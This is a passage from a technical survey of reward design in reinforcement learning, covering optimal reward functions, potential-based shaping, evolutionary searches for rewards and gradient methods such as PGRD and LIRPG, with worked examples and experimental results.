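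In lifetimes of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent can learn to fish but has too little time left to profit from it. The best reward function for these lifetimes strongly rewards eating worms and strongly punishes eating fish, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward function rewards eating fish and punishes eating worms, which stops the agent from eating its bait. Agents that learned from the designer's reward plus the best constant switched to fishing only when lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. Even in longer lifetimes, the reward function found by search kept an advantage worth about 450 fish.

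In their last experiment, Sorg and colleagues used Acrobot, an existing standard test in which a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line. The designer scores the agent by how many steps it needs to do this 50 times. The agent uses Q-learning and groups similar arm positions together because it cannot store a value for every one. A reward for height improved its score at every resolution of this grouping except the coarsest, and changing the reward often helped more than changing the resolution.

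The best reward per step was about $h - 0.1$, where $h$ is the height of the tip and the line is at 0.5. A perfect maximiser of this reward might never finish, because each step with the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 gives a positive reward. If the arm can stay there, keeping it below the line yields more reward than crossing it. The reward worked for a learner that did not find or follow that policy.

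In these experiments, the researchers guessed which features might help and searched for the weights. For one limit on planning, Sorg instead derived a reward with a mathematical guarantee. The agent assigns probabilities to the worlds it might be in. An ideal planner would work out how each future observation would change those probabilities, but this takes too much computation. A simpler planner averages the possible worlds into one and treats that average as certain, so it gives no value to gathering information. Sorg adds a reward that increases with the agent's uncertainty, measured by the variance of its beliefs. He proves that with a suitable weight on this reward, the agent will, with high probability, perform nearly as well as possible after a bounded amount of experience.

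### Potential-based shaping

The cliff penalty makes a different route best under the agent's reward. Researchers who add rewards to speed up learning usually want to avoid changing which behavior is best. Sorg recounts that in 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and gave it a small bonus for riding in the right direction. Without a matching penalty for riding in the wrong direction, the agent went in circles and never reached the goal.

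Potential-based shaping, introduced by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prevents this. The designer picks a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives every state a number. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The extra rewards along a path of $T$ steps, discounted like any others, add up to

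$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because each step adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ and the next step subtracts the same amount, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. Without discounting, a bicycle that rides in a circle back to its starting state therefore gains no shaping reward. In a task that goes on forever with $\gamma$ below 1 and a bounded potential, the term for the last state shrinks to zero as the task continues, and the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent cannot influence. Every policy's return from a given starting state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

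Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes it, potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that preserves the optimal policies whatever the environment's transition rules. The paper proves that this holds even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about those rules. Other researchers have extended the method to potentials that also depend on the action or the time step.

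Because of this guarantee, shaping can't help the cliff agent. Both routes start and end at the same places, and the example has no discounting, so shaping adds $c = \Phi(\text{goal}) - \Phi(\text{start})$ to each route's total reward. The planner rates the short route at 6 + *c* and the long one at 4 + *c*, so it still takes the short one. If the designer gives every square on the cliff edge a potential of −10 and all other squares 0, the agent loses 10 when it steps onto the edge and gets 10 back when it steps off at the goal. An ordinary penalty works because the agent never gets it back.

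Shaping preserves the best policy in whatever world the planner applies the reward to. This planner applies it to its own model, where the agent never slips and the short route is best. Shaping is therefore guaranteed to preserve the planner's mistaken choice of the short route.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

For agents that learn from experience, shaping can change behaviour for a while. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learning agents. One gets the shaping reward. The other gets only the ordinary reward, but $\Phi(s)$ is added to all its starting values for state $s$. If both have the same experiences, they make identical updates. When an action earns reward $r$ and leads from $s$ to $s'$, the first agent adjusts its entry in proportion to the error

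$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The second agent's entries are larger by the potential of their state. Its error is therefore

$$r + \gamma\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big]$$

The two expressions are equal, so the tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$. That difference is the same for every action in a state, and most exploration rules depend only on the differences between action values. Under those rules, the two agents choose actions with the same probabilities.

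Wiewiora concludes that an agent with a table of values should use the potential as its starting values instead of adding a shaping reward. Shaping may still be useful when there are too many states for a table. His result also explains why shaping is safe for an agent that can learn until its values converge, since the influence of starting values fades with experience. But a bad potential can make learning very slow. When the agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time to first reach it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

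### Where shaping helps a limited planner

Shaping can also help planners that cannot look ahead to the end of a task. If the cliff planner looked only two steps ahead, it would rate both routes at −2. With a potential of −10 on the cliff-edge squares, it would rate the short route at −12 and start on the long one, because it would count the loss for stepping onto the edge but not the offsetting gain at the goal.

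For a planner that looks $H$ steps ahead, shaping adds $\gamma^{H}\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the value of each path. All the paths start in the current state, so the added terms differ only in the potential of the state where the planner stops looking. Game-playing programs have long used a leaf evaluation, a score for the positions where the search stops, and Sorg proves that shaping and leaf evaluation rank paths identically. If short foresight is the planner's only error, the ideal potential is the true value of each state, and no other reward can do better.

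Many planners also save time by sampling a few possible outcomes of each action instead of considering all of them, so their estimates can be wrong at every step of a path. Unlike shaping, which can only adjust the end of the path, a general reward can adjust any step.

Sorg compared general rewards with potentials in a 5 by 5 maze with eight pits, where one move in five goes sideways. The planner sampled only two outcomes per action. General rewards led to better scores at every planning depth he tested. Even with the true values at the edge of the search, the planner did worse looking three steps ahead than one, because the sampling errors grew with depth.

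The results in the board game Othello were less clear. The program simulated 100 lines of play before each move, and both kinds of reward used one weight for each of the 64 squares. General rewards had no advantage over shaping at a depth of 2 moves and did better at 16, but at 32 the best results of the two methods did not differ significantly. Sorg suspects that 100 simulations were too few for even a general reward to correct the errors in such long lines of play.

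According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot learning to run, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler added rewards, which lack potential-based shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Several earlier studies reported that potential-based shaping speeds up learning, but mostly in grid worlds or other systems with few variables.

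### Change the reward or improve the agent?

If the reward could be anything, it would be trivial to show that a different reward can help a limited agent. Sorg notes that a designer who already knows the best policy can give 0 for each action that follows it and −1 for any other. Even an agent that looks only one step ahead would then behave perfectly, because the reward already encodes the best policy. Cases where a simple reward is enough are more interesting. In the Dark Room, a reward with three weights brought the agent close to the best result possible without entering the room.

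Finding those weights still took many simulated lifetimes. Sorg does not settle whether the same computation would be better used on the agent itself, for example on deeper planning. He also does not count the computation needed to calculate a complicated reward at every step. In the cliff example, a planner that kept a record of its falls would need no penalty and would return to the short route if the slips stopped. The penalty is attractive only if changing the planner is impossible or takes more work than finding the right reward.

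## Reward functions found by evolution

In most of the experiments above, researchers chose a few features or state variables by hand, and the search only set the numbers attached to them. Niekum wanted the search to find the relevant variables too. He points out that Singh and colleagues used exhaustive search to study where rewards come from, not as a practical method. In 2010 he tried to make searching for rewards practical with genetic programming, which evolves programs by testing them, keeping the better ones and changing them at random.

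### From a table to a program

Exhaustive search was feasible in the Hungry-Thirsty grid because the reward depended only on hunger and thirst, so each candidate reward function was a list of four numbers. If the reward can also depend on which of the 36 squares the agent occupies, each candidate is a table of 144 numbers. Even with two possible values for each number, there would be 2¹⁴⁴ tables, or about 2 × 10⁴³. A program can be far shorter than the table it computes because it can omit variables that don't affect the reward.

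Niekum's candidates are programs in Push, a programming language for evolutionary search. A Push program is a sequence of numbers, variables and operations that the computer runs from left to right. It places each number or variable on top of a stack. An operation removes the top items, combines them and puts the result back. Here is an invented example, in which *hungry* and *thirsty* are 1 when true and 0 when false:

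$$1 \quad \textit{hungry} \quad - \quad 0.04 \quad \textit{thirsty} \quad \times \quad -$$

This program computes 1 − *hungry* − 0.04 × *thirsty*. The agent gets 1 when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0 when it is only hungry, and −0.04 when it is both.

If the stack holds too few items for an operation, the computer skips it. Suppose a random change deletes *thirsty* from the example. The multiplication now applies to 0.04 and 1 − *hungry*, and the computer skips the last subtraction because only one number is left. The resulting program still runs, and it rewards eating and ignores thirst. Every random edit leaves a program that runs, which is useful because the search makes a great many edits.

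The search goes as follows:

1. Generate a population of random programs.
2. For each program, draw environments with food and water in random corners. In each one, an inexperienced agent learns for a lifetime, with the program's output as its reward.
3. Score the program by how many steps its agents spend without hunger.
4. Pick parents mainly from the high scorers. Make new programs by changing pieces of one parent or splicing two parents together.
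5. Return to step 2 with the new programs, and keep the best program found so far.

### Results in the Hungry-Thirsty grid

With hunger and thirst as inputs, evolution found a reward function that led agents to eat more than the best one from the exhaustive search did. Both searches had the same information, but the exhaustive search could use only a coarse list of values, while an evolved program could output any number. Niekum credits the improvement to this finer adjustment, which is plausible because fitness in the exhaustive search had a narrow peak at a thirst penalty of 0.04.

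When Niekum added the agent's two coordinates as inputs, the search found a slightly better reward function. This search lagged behind the two-input search until around the tenth generation, then overtook it. Food and water are always in corners, so the function could use position to discourage agents from lingering elsewhere, even though the food's location varies between environments. Niekum plots the agents' fitness but doesn't print any of the evolved programs, so it is unclear whether the function did this.

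To test whether useless inputs would disrupt the search, he also added two or four "distractors", random whole numbers from 0 to 4 that had nothing to do with the task. Two distractors multiply the number of possible inputs by 25, and four by 625, yet evolution slowed relatively little. A program that uses a distractor adds noise to the agent's reward and probably makes learning harder, so selection favours programs that leave it out.

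Niekum suggests that the method may work on much larger problems, but the evidence is thin. It consists of curves from one small grid that show the best score found so far. That score cannot fall, and it can rise through luck as well as through real improvement.

*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) reports a fuller set of experiments. W. Langdon, in his bibliography of genetic programming, describes the improvement as statistically significant but apparently slight when the environment stays the same, and larger when it changes or when agents live only briefly.

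Langdon also describes the evolved function as an addition to the usual reward, whereas Niekum's own summary presents evolved functions as alternatives to it. This makes little difference to which reward functions the search can find, because the usual reward in this domain depends only on hunger, which is one of the program's inputs. A program can therefore cancel the usual reward exactly and replace it with any other reward it can express. Adding the two would mainly help early in the search, when an agent with a useless random program would still get some reward for eating.

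### Where a search for rewards should pay off

Niekum and colleagues expect reward search to help most when environments differ from one agent to the next, when an environment changes over time, or when agents live only briefly. The reasons follow from what a reward function can store.

If an agent will only face one fixed environment, the designer can train a policy once and copy it. A good reward function is more useful when environments differ. If water is in a different corner than it was in training, an agent with a copied policy would go to the wrong corner, but a reward for relieving thirst would still apply.

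In a nonstationary environment, conditions change during the agent's life. After each change, some of what the agent has learned is no longer correct, and it has to learn again. A reward that speeds up learning helps after every change instead of only once.

Learning speed matters more when an agent's lifetime is short. Suppose two reward functions eventually lead to the same behaviour, but one gets the agent there 10,000 steps sooner. That is 13% of a lifetime of 75,000 steps, but half of a lifetime of 20,000. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, when the agent's lifetime was too short to learn and profit from the best behaviour, the best reward function steered it towards an easier one.

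A short follow-up by Niekum, Spector and Barto (2011), *Evolution of reward functions for reinforcement learning*, restates the approach and refers readers to the 2010 paper for results.

### Earlier evolutionary searches

Researchers had evolved rewards long before 2010. In 1991 Ackley and Littman gave each simulated agent two neural networks (recounted in Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021, *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*). An evaluation network computed the agent's reward, using inherited weights that stayed fixed for life. An action network chose what to do, starting from inherited weights that changed as the agent learned. Evolution could therefore encode a useful behaviour either as a reward for it or as an inborn tendency towards it. Niekum's agents inherit no such tendencies, so any benefit from evolution must come through the reward. He notes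 that Ackley and Littman analysed their results only as evolutionary biology, not as a way to build better learners.

In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, which Singh and colleagues considered the closest study to their own, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya evolved potential-based shaping rewards together with the learning algorithm's settings. A search limited to such rewards can make the agent learn faster but cannot change which behaviour is best under its reward.

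Uchibe and Doya published a related search in 2008 that used embodied evolution, in which agents reproduce through their own encounters and circumstances instead of a central ranking. Niekum says that this work, too, explored only shaping rewards. He wanted reward functions that define a new problem, with a solution close to the original one but easier to learn. Redefining the problem allows a reward like the one for opening boxes, but it also removes the guarantee that the agent's best policy is best for the designer.

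Others soon used genetic programming for the same purpose. *Evolutionary approach of reward function for reinforcement learning using genetic programming* (2011) uses it to replace robot rewards that people had built by trial and error.

### Pong: eight rewards and three goals

Muszyński and colleagues evolved rewards for the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. They divided the screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle. Each reward function assigns 0 or 1 to each region, and on each step the agent gets the value for the region the ball is in. This allows only eight possible reward functions, a number they kept small so that they could also test every candidate.

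The designers had three goals: to win points, to lose points, and to keep each rally going as long as possible. For each goal, the search began with the same three random candidates. The agents learned from the screen's pixels with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. After each additional million steps of training, the search tested the agents for 100,000 steps, dropped the worst candidate for each goal, and added untried candidates until it ran out of them. The table shows the rewards that survived.

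| Goal | Ball behind opponent | Ball between paddles | Ball behind agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win points | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lose points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long rallies | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the goal was to lose, the selected reward function always returned zero, so the agent had nothing to learn from. It lost an average of 1,342 points per test, about as many as an agent that received a reward of 1 whenever the ball was behind its own paddle (1,349). A player that moved at random lost only 981 because it sometimes hit the ball by accident. An outer loop can evidently select an uninformative reward function if the goal is easy enough.

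The best reward for long rallies gives the agent 1 when the ball gets past the opponent, even though that ends the rally. Agents with this reward kept the ball in play for an average of 187 steps, the same as agents rewarded only when the ball was between the paddles. Agents with a hand-written reward of 1 for every step on which neither side scored averaged 155.

The obvious hand-written reward for winning is 1 for each point scored. Agents with this reward scored more points on average than those with the evolved one, 361 against 337, but their progress was less steady. After three million steps they scored no points, and after nine million they were slightly behind, at 482 against 505. Muszyński and colleagues emphasise that training was steadier with the evolved reward. They also calculate that the hand-written reward would have missed the final round of the search 39% of the time because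 its agents did badly early in training. A search that scores half-trained agents therefore tends to select rewards that work early, even when others do better later.

### Capture the Flag: evolving rewards during training

In the searches described so far, each new reward function starts with an untrained agent. Jaderberg and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained a population of agents to play Capture the Flag, a team game in which players move through a three-dimensional world to take the other side's flag. The agents received only the screen's pixels and the game's points as input.

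Winning a match comes too late and too rarely to guide individual actions, so each agent also had an internal reward. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes two training loops. In the inner loop, each agent learns to maximise its discounted internal rewards, which can favour intermediate goals such as capturing a flag. The outer loop, population-based training, regularly replaces agents that do badly with copies of agents that do well, changing both the copies' internal rewards and the settings of their learning algorithm.

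A copy keeps the trained network of the agent it came from, so testing a new reward doesn't require training an agent from scratch. But this means the search scores a reward by how well it works for an agent that can already play to some extent, whereas in the definition of the optimal reward function, the agent learns from the reward for its entire life. A reward that suits a skilled player may be useless to a beginner, and as the population improves, it can shift from rewards that suit beginners to rewards that suit skilled players.

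The trained agents won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. The agents also had a new network design that worked on several timescales and trained with a varied population on random maps, so their win rate doesn't show how much the internal rewards contributed.

### Evolution without a fitness score

All these searches rank candidates by a score that a designer wrote. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) removed the score and let a simulated population live, reproduce and die. Agents move around a walled two-dimensional area and eat food to gain energy. An agent's chance of dying at each step is higher when it is older or has less energy, and its chance of having a child is higher when it has more energy. A child receives 40% of its parent's energy and a slightly changed copy of the parent's reward function, but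 its policy starts random.

The reward function has two weights that can evolve:

$$r = w_{\text{food}}\, n + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a|$$

Here $n$ is the number of food items the agent eats at that step, and $|a|$ is the strength of its movement. Movement uses energy, so Kanagawa and Doya expected a positive weight for food and a negative weight for movement.

The weights for food and movement both began close to zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive for almost all agents in all five runs, and usually above 4. The movement weight was slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya call the positive movement weights surprising, because a reward for moving can make agents too active to forage efficiently. They guess that this reward helps newborn agents explore before they have eaten anything.

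Their figures support this guess. The average agent lived 6,310 steps and updated its policy only once every 1,024 steps, or about six times in its life. An agent with so little time to learn from food could gain a lot from a signal it gets at every step.

The reward for movement can also be far larger than the reward for food. The energy figures imply a typical movement strength of 50 to 100. At a strength of 50 and a weight of 1, movement gives the agent 0.5 per step. Agents ate about one item per 1,000 steps, so food gives an average of 0.01 per step even at the highest permitted food weight, 10. The lineage survives because running around brings agents into contact with food, but someone who looked only at this reward function might conclude that running around was the agent's purpose.

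The weights that evolved depended on the environment. When the food periodically moved to a different area, the movement weight became mostly negative in all five runs, even though agents lived about as long and ate about as much as before. In a smaller arena with denser food, the average life lasted 120,668 steps and the weights barely evolved. Agents there survived with almost any reward, so selection only weakly favored some weights over others. This resembles the Pong agents that could lose without any reward. When Kanagawa and Doya added foods that had little energy or were poisonous, the weights for these less important foods were less stable than the weight for normal food.

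The researchers still influenced the outcome through the rules for energy, birth and death, which they tuned to keep the population alive. When they doubled the energy cost of movement, the population went extinct in all ten test runs. The simulation's rules act as a fitness function, but nobody can tell from them in advance exactly which behaviour they favour.

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) argue that evolution slowly aligns the reward function with fitness. They also argue that as agents evolve, they change their environment and its fitness function, so reward and fitness diverge again.

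### What a designer can learn from reading the reward

People can read an evolved program more easily than a reward computed by a neural network. Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) make this their aim in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*. They evolve small trees of operations such as addition, cosine and minimum, and a policy network learns from the reward that the tree computes. They claim that the trees are easier to analyse than a network with thousands of parameters, but not that they are interpretable.

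Sheikh and colleagues print one evolved reward, for PixelCopter, a game in which the player steers a helicopter past obstacles. The reward has 22 operations and takes eight inputs, including the helicopter's position and speed, its distances from the floor and ceiling, and the agent's action. They say it appears to rely on trigonometric functions of position.

Working through the program gives a different answer. Call the action $a$. The last line of the program returns

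$$r = \min\!\left(\frac{a}{10},\; z\right)$$

where $z$ is 1 if two intermediate quantities are exactly equal and 0 otherwise. One of these quantities is minus an absolute value, so it is never above zero. The other is either $a^2$ or a number that is at least 0.1, so it is never below zero. They can be equal only when both are zero, which requires $a = 0$, and then the smaller of 0 and 1 is 0. For every possible input, the whole program therefore reduces to

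$$r = \min\!\left(\frac{a}{10},\; 0\right)$$

The position, speed and obstacles do not affect the reward. If the game's actions are numbered 0 and 1, as is usual in such games, the reward is always zero.

Sheikh and colleagues nevertheless report that agents trained only on evolved rewards reached the maximum performance in this game. The printed tree is an example from the end of training and may not belong to the best agent. Selection may also have contributed to this performance, because the method repeatedly ranks agents by game score and keeps the best. In the full method, half of the 50 policies don't learn from any reward and evolve directly by game score. The two halves share their experience, and the final result is the best policy from either half.

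This full method beat direct evolution alone on three of four simulated robot tasks, which suggests that the reward-trained half helped. But agents that learned only from evolved rewards did poorly on all four, so a good final score is weak evidence that the evolved reward function is good.

A designer can read a reward function and see that it ignores the task, depends on a variable it shouldn't, or rewards some side activity more than the goal, but can't tell from reading it what a particular agent will learn. For example, someone has to train agents to find out that 0.04 is the right thirst penalty in a Hungry-Thirsty program.

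### What the search costs

Evolution needs only a score for each candidate. The reward program can contain sudden jumps and if-then rules, the agent can use any learning algorithm, and the designer can score anything that can be counted, such as the length of a rally. The price is the training. If a search runs for $G$ generations with $N$ candidates each, and tests every candidate in $K$ environments for a lifetime of $T$ steps, it takes

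$$G \times N \times K \times T \text{ steps.}$$

The exhaustive search in Hungry-Thirsty has 3,240 candidate rewards and lifetimes of 75,000 steps, so testing each candidate in just one environment takes 243 million steps. If the winning reward saved every later agent 10,000 steps of learning, it would take 24,300 agents to save as many steps as the search used. A reliable search needs many environments per candidate, which raises both totals. The search is worthwhile if simulations are easy to run and experience in the real task is hard to get, or if a great many agents will use the same reward.

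Simulation is sometimes fast. Kanagawa and Doya's runs total over a billion steps across all agents, and each run took 10 to 12 hours on one graphics processor, though their world is simple and their networks are small. Sheikh and colleagues trained for 150 million frames on each robot task and acknowledge that their method needs much more experience than standard algorithms that learn from a ready-made reward. They attribute this mainly to the search for a reward function.

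A fair test of evolution also has to compare it with searches that need less computation. Gulčíková (2025, *Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning*) evolved added rewards for CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. She made the task's own reward sparse and scored candidates on smooth learning as well as final performance. In some cases, agents with an evolved reward learned up to 15 times faster than agents without one, and the reward still worked after she changed the physics of the task. But randomly generated reward functions also helped. Evolution's advantage over them appeared mainly with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and was less clear with DQN. Part of the benefit may come simply from giving the agent more frequent rewards.

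CartPole is a small task, so random search has a good chance of finding a useful reward function. Evolution should have a larger advantage over random search when good reward functions are rare and resemble one another, because modifying the best candidates so far is then more likely to produce better ones.

Some recent work tries to make each change to a reward function less random. In *$R^2E$* (2026), a language model combines parts of the two best reward functions and edits the result. *Habitats* (2026) applies open-ended evolution to agents' objectives. Selection still gets little information from each trial. In Niekum's search, an agent's lifetime of learning produces one score for a program, and that score doesn't indicate which number in the program to change, or in which direction.

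## Learning the reward by gradient while the agent learns

Unlike an evolutionary search, a gradient method calculates how a small change in each parameter of the reward function would affect the designer's measure, then changes all the parameters in the direction that improves it. It can often do this from a small part of one lifetime. But it requires that the reward function's parameters vary smoothly and that the designer can differentiate the process that turns rewards into behaviour.

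### Tuning a planner's reward

This approach was first applied to planning agents, because a planner turns rewards into behaviour by a fixed calculation. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) used an agent that plans $d$ steps ahead with a model of its world. The agent scores each action by the best discounted reward it can plan for, and chooses higher-scoring actions more often. Their method, PGRD (policy gradient for reward design), adjusts the parameters $\eta$ of the reward function the agent plans with and leaves the planner unchanged.

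PGRD needs to know how much each action's score $Q^d$ depends on each reward parameter. A second calculation, which closely resembles planning, gives the answer:

$$\nabla_\eta Q^{d}(o,a) = \nabla_\eta R(o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o'\mid o,a)\, \nabla_\eta Q^{d-1}(o',b^{*})$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes, $T(o'\mid o,a)$ is the model's probability of observing $o'$ next, and $b^{*}$ is the best next action in the plan. For example, if a parameter is a bonus for standing on a certain square, its gradient is the discounted number of steps the agent plans to spend on that square.

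After each action, PGRD computes how changing the reward parameters would have made that action more likely, and adds the result to a running total that decays over time. When the designer's reward arrives, PGRD moves the parameters in the direction of this total, in proportion to the reward. Sorg and colleagues prove that with a fixed model and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, the parameters converge, typically to a local optimum of the designer's return. To their knowledge, no earlier algorithm improved a reward function within a single agent's lifetime.

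At depth 0, an action's score is just its reward. The reward function is then a table of preferences among actions, and PGRD becomes an existing policy-gradient method called OLPOMDP. Planning further ahead does not limit what the agent can learn to do. For any table of scores $C$, the reward

$$R(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o'\mid o,a)\max_{a'} C(o',a')$$

leads a planner with unlimited foresight to compute exactly $C$, even if its model is wrong. A sufficiently flexible reward function can therefore store a complete policy, and its values need not describe any outcome that the designer wants.

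Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD in a foraging world where the agent could see the worm. Food was never more than six steps away, so a planner of depth 6 gained nothing from a new reward, but shallower planners ate more once PGRD adjusted their rewards. Planners of every depth approached the best possible rate of eating when each pair of observation and action had its own reward. When the reward instead used a few features, based on eating and on how recently the agent had visited a place or acted there, planners of depth 3 to 5 reached that rate sooner, but shallower ones never reached it.

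In another test, the model left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, and the agent that ignored the model learned fastest. Planners of every depth still eventually reached the best rate, as the formula for $R$ implies they can.

*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) extended PGRD to Atari games. Before each decision, the planner used the game emulator to simulate 100 continuations of up to 100 frames. A neural network took the last four screens as input and computed a bonus for each action, which the planner added to the change in game score. The original PGRD gradient was noisy enough that the network's parameters could diverge, so Guo and colleagues subtracted a running average from the reward to reduce the noise.

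The learned bonus significantly improved the planner's score on 18 of 25 games. The score rose more than tenfold on four of them, including Breakout, and between twofold and tenfold on seven others. The planner with the bonus also had more computing time, 300 milliseconds per decision instead of 200. Training changed only the reward function, so whatever the agent learned from up to 5,000 games was stored there.

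### Back-propagating through a lifetime of learning

Differentiating through an agent that learns is harder, because each reward changes the agent's value estimates, which change its later actions and therefore what it learns next. Dabney and Barto (2010) worked backwards through this whole chain in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*. They call the part of the agent that gives rewards the critic, though most researchers use that word for a value function.

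The agent learns with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, and its reward function stays fixed for a lifetime. A second table estimates how much fitness each action will lead to. When the lifetime ends, the method makes one pass from the last step to the first, applying the chain rule at each step to compute the gradient of estimated fitness with respect to the reward function. It uses this gradient to improve the reward function for the next agent.

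In the Hungry-Thirsty domain, the method started from random negative rewards and took just over 100 iterations, which ran in minutes. Agents with the resulting reward function ate almost as much as agents with the best one found by exhaustive search. However, a lifetime in which the agent never ate gave no gradient. Dabney and Barto dealt with these lifetimes by changing the rewards at random, mostly for the actions the agent had taken most often.

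They also asked whether an optimal value function would make a good reward, since it already measures how promising each action is. In a grid with three rooms and one goal, this reward did worse than random negative rewards because the agent kept looping through states with positive rewards instead of going to the goal. A potential-based shaping reward computed from the same value function worked well, since it gives the agent no reason to loop.

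Dabney and Barto suggested that going back over only the last few steps would allow updates within an agent's lifetime, but did not try it.

### LIRPG: one policy update at a time

The 2018 method of Zheng and colleagues, which they call LIRPG (learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient), differentiates through a single policy update. Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\eta$ for those of the intrinsic reward function. The policy moves first. For an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, LIRPG adds up the extrinsic rewards and the weighted intrinsic rewards that follow:

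$$G^{ex+in}_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\big[r^{ex}_i + \lambda\, r^{in}_\eta(s_i,a_i)\big]$$

It then takes an ordinary policy-gradient step of size $\alpha$:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, G^{ex+in}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Moving the policy's parameters along the gradient of the action's log-probability makes the action more likely, and the return determines how far they move.

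The reward function moves second, and its objective is the extrinsic return $J^{ex}$ alone. The parameters $\eta$ do not appear in that return, but they helped to determine $\theta'$, and $\theta'$ determines how the agent will act. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\eta J^{ex} = \nabla_{\theta'} J^{ex}\;\nabla_\eta \theta'$$

This is the meta-gradient, the derivative of extrinsic return with respect to the reward's parameters, taken through the agent's own learning update. Its second factor comes from differentiating the policy update. LIRPG treats the old parameters $\theta$ as constants, and the extrinsic rewards do not contain $\eta$, so only the intrinsic rewards contribute:

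$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha\lambda \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r^{in}_\eta(s_i,a_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

This factor describes how the policy would have moved under a slightly different reward function, and $\nabla_{\theta'} J^{ex}$ gives the direction that would earn it more extrinsic reward. If raising a reward parameter would have pushed the policy in that direction, LIRPG raises the parameter. The change is the meta-gradient times a step size $\beta$.

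Strictly, estimating $\nabla_{\theta'} J^{ex}$ requires a new episode, because the updated policy has not acted yet. LIRPG saves that experience by reusing the old episode with importance sampling, which reweights data from one policy to make an estimate about another:

$$\nabla_{\theta'} J^{ex} \approx G^{ex}_t\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta'} \pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Dividing by the old probability compensates for actions the old policy rarely took. This corrects for the choice at step $t$, but not for later choices or the different states the new policy would reach, so it is accurate only if one update changes the policy only a little.

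### A two-action example

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The first earns an extrinsic reward of 1 and the second earns 0. The agent picks the first with probability $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and $\theta$ starts at 0, so the probability starts at 0.5. The intrinsic reward is a bonus $b$ on the first action, which also starts at 0. All step sizes and weights are 1, and the updates use averages instead of random samples.

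The slope of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(\theta)[1-\sigma(\theta)]$, which is 0.25 at the start. The policy update is therefore

$$\theta' = 0 + 0.25\,(1+b) = 0.25$$

and the probability of the first action rises to 0.562. A slightly larger bonus would have moved $\theta'$ by 0.25 per unit of bonus. At the new policy, extrinsic return rises by $0.562 \times 0.438 \approx 0.246$ per unit of $\theta'$. The meta-gradient is the product:

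$$\frac{dJ^{ex}}{db} = 0.246 \times 0.25 \approx 0.0615$$

The bonus therefore rises to 0.0615, even though the designer's reward already ranked the two actions correctly. Continued updates would give the following values.

| Policy updates so far | Probability of first action | Bonus | Next meta-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.0615 |
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.062 | 0.0577 |
| 5 | 0.779 | 0.245 | 0.0260 |
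| 10 | 0.894 | 0.330 | 0.0081 |

The bonus keeps growing because a larger one would always have made the last update bigger. After ten updates, the policy picks the first action with probability 0.894, compared with 0.871 without any bonus. But the meta-gradient contains the slope of $\sigma$ twice, once for the old policy and once for the new, and the slope approaches zero as the policy becomes certain. At a probability of 0.99, the meta-gradient is about 0.0001, so the bonus levels off, at about 0.40.

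If the policy had started with a probability of 0.9, the bonus would have levelled off at about 0.09. The designer values the two actions the same way in both cases, but the first policy had more left to learn. The final bonus therefore reflects how much it helped with past updates, not how much the designer values the first action.

### Results on Atari games and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues added LIRPG to A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and trained agents on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps each per game. Agents with the learned reward scored higher than plain A2C agents on all 15 games. The improvement was more than 10% on nine games, on a scale normalised by human scores. The learned-reward agents also beat agents that received a small constant bonus for every step they stayed alive, except on Space Invaders and Asterix.

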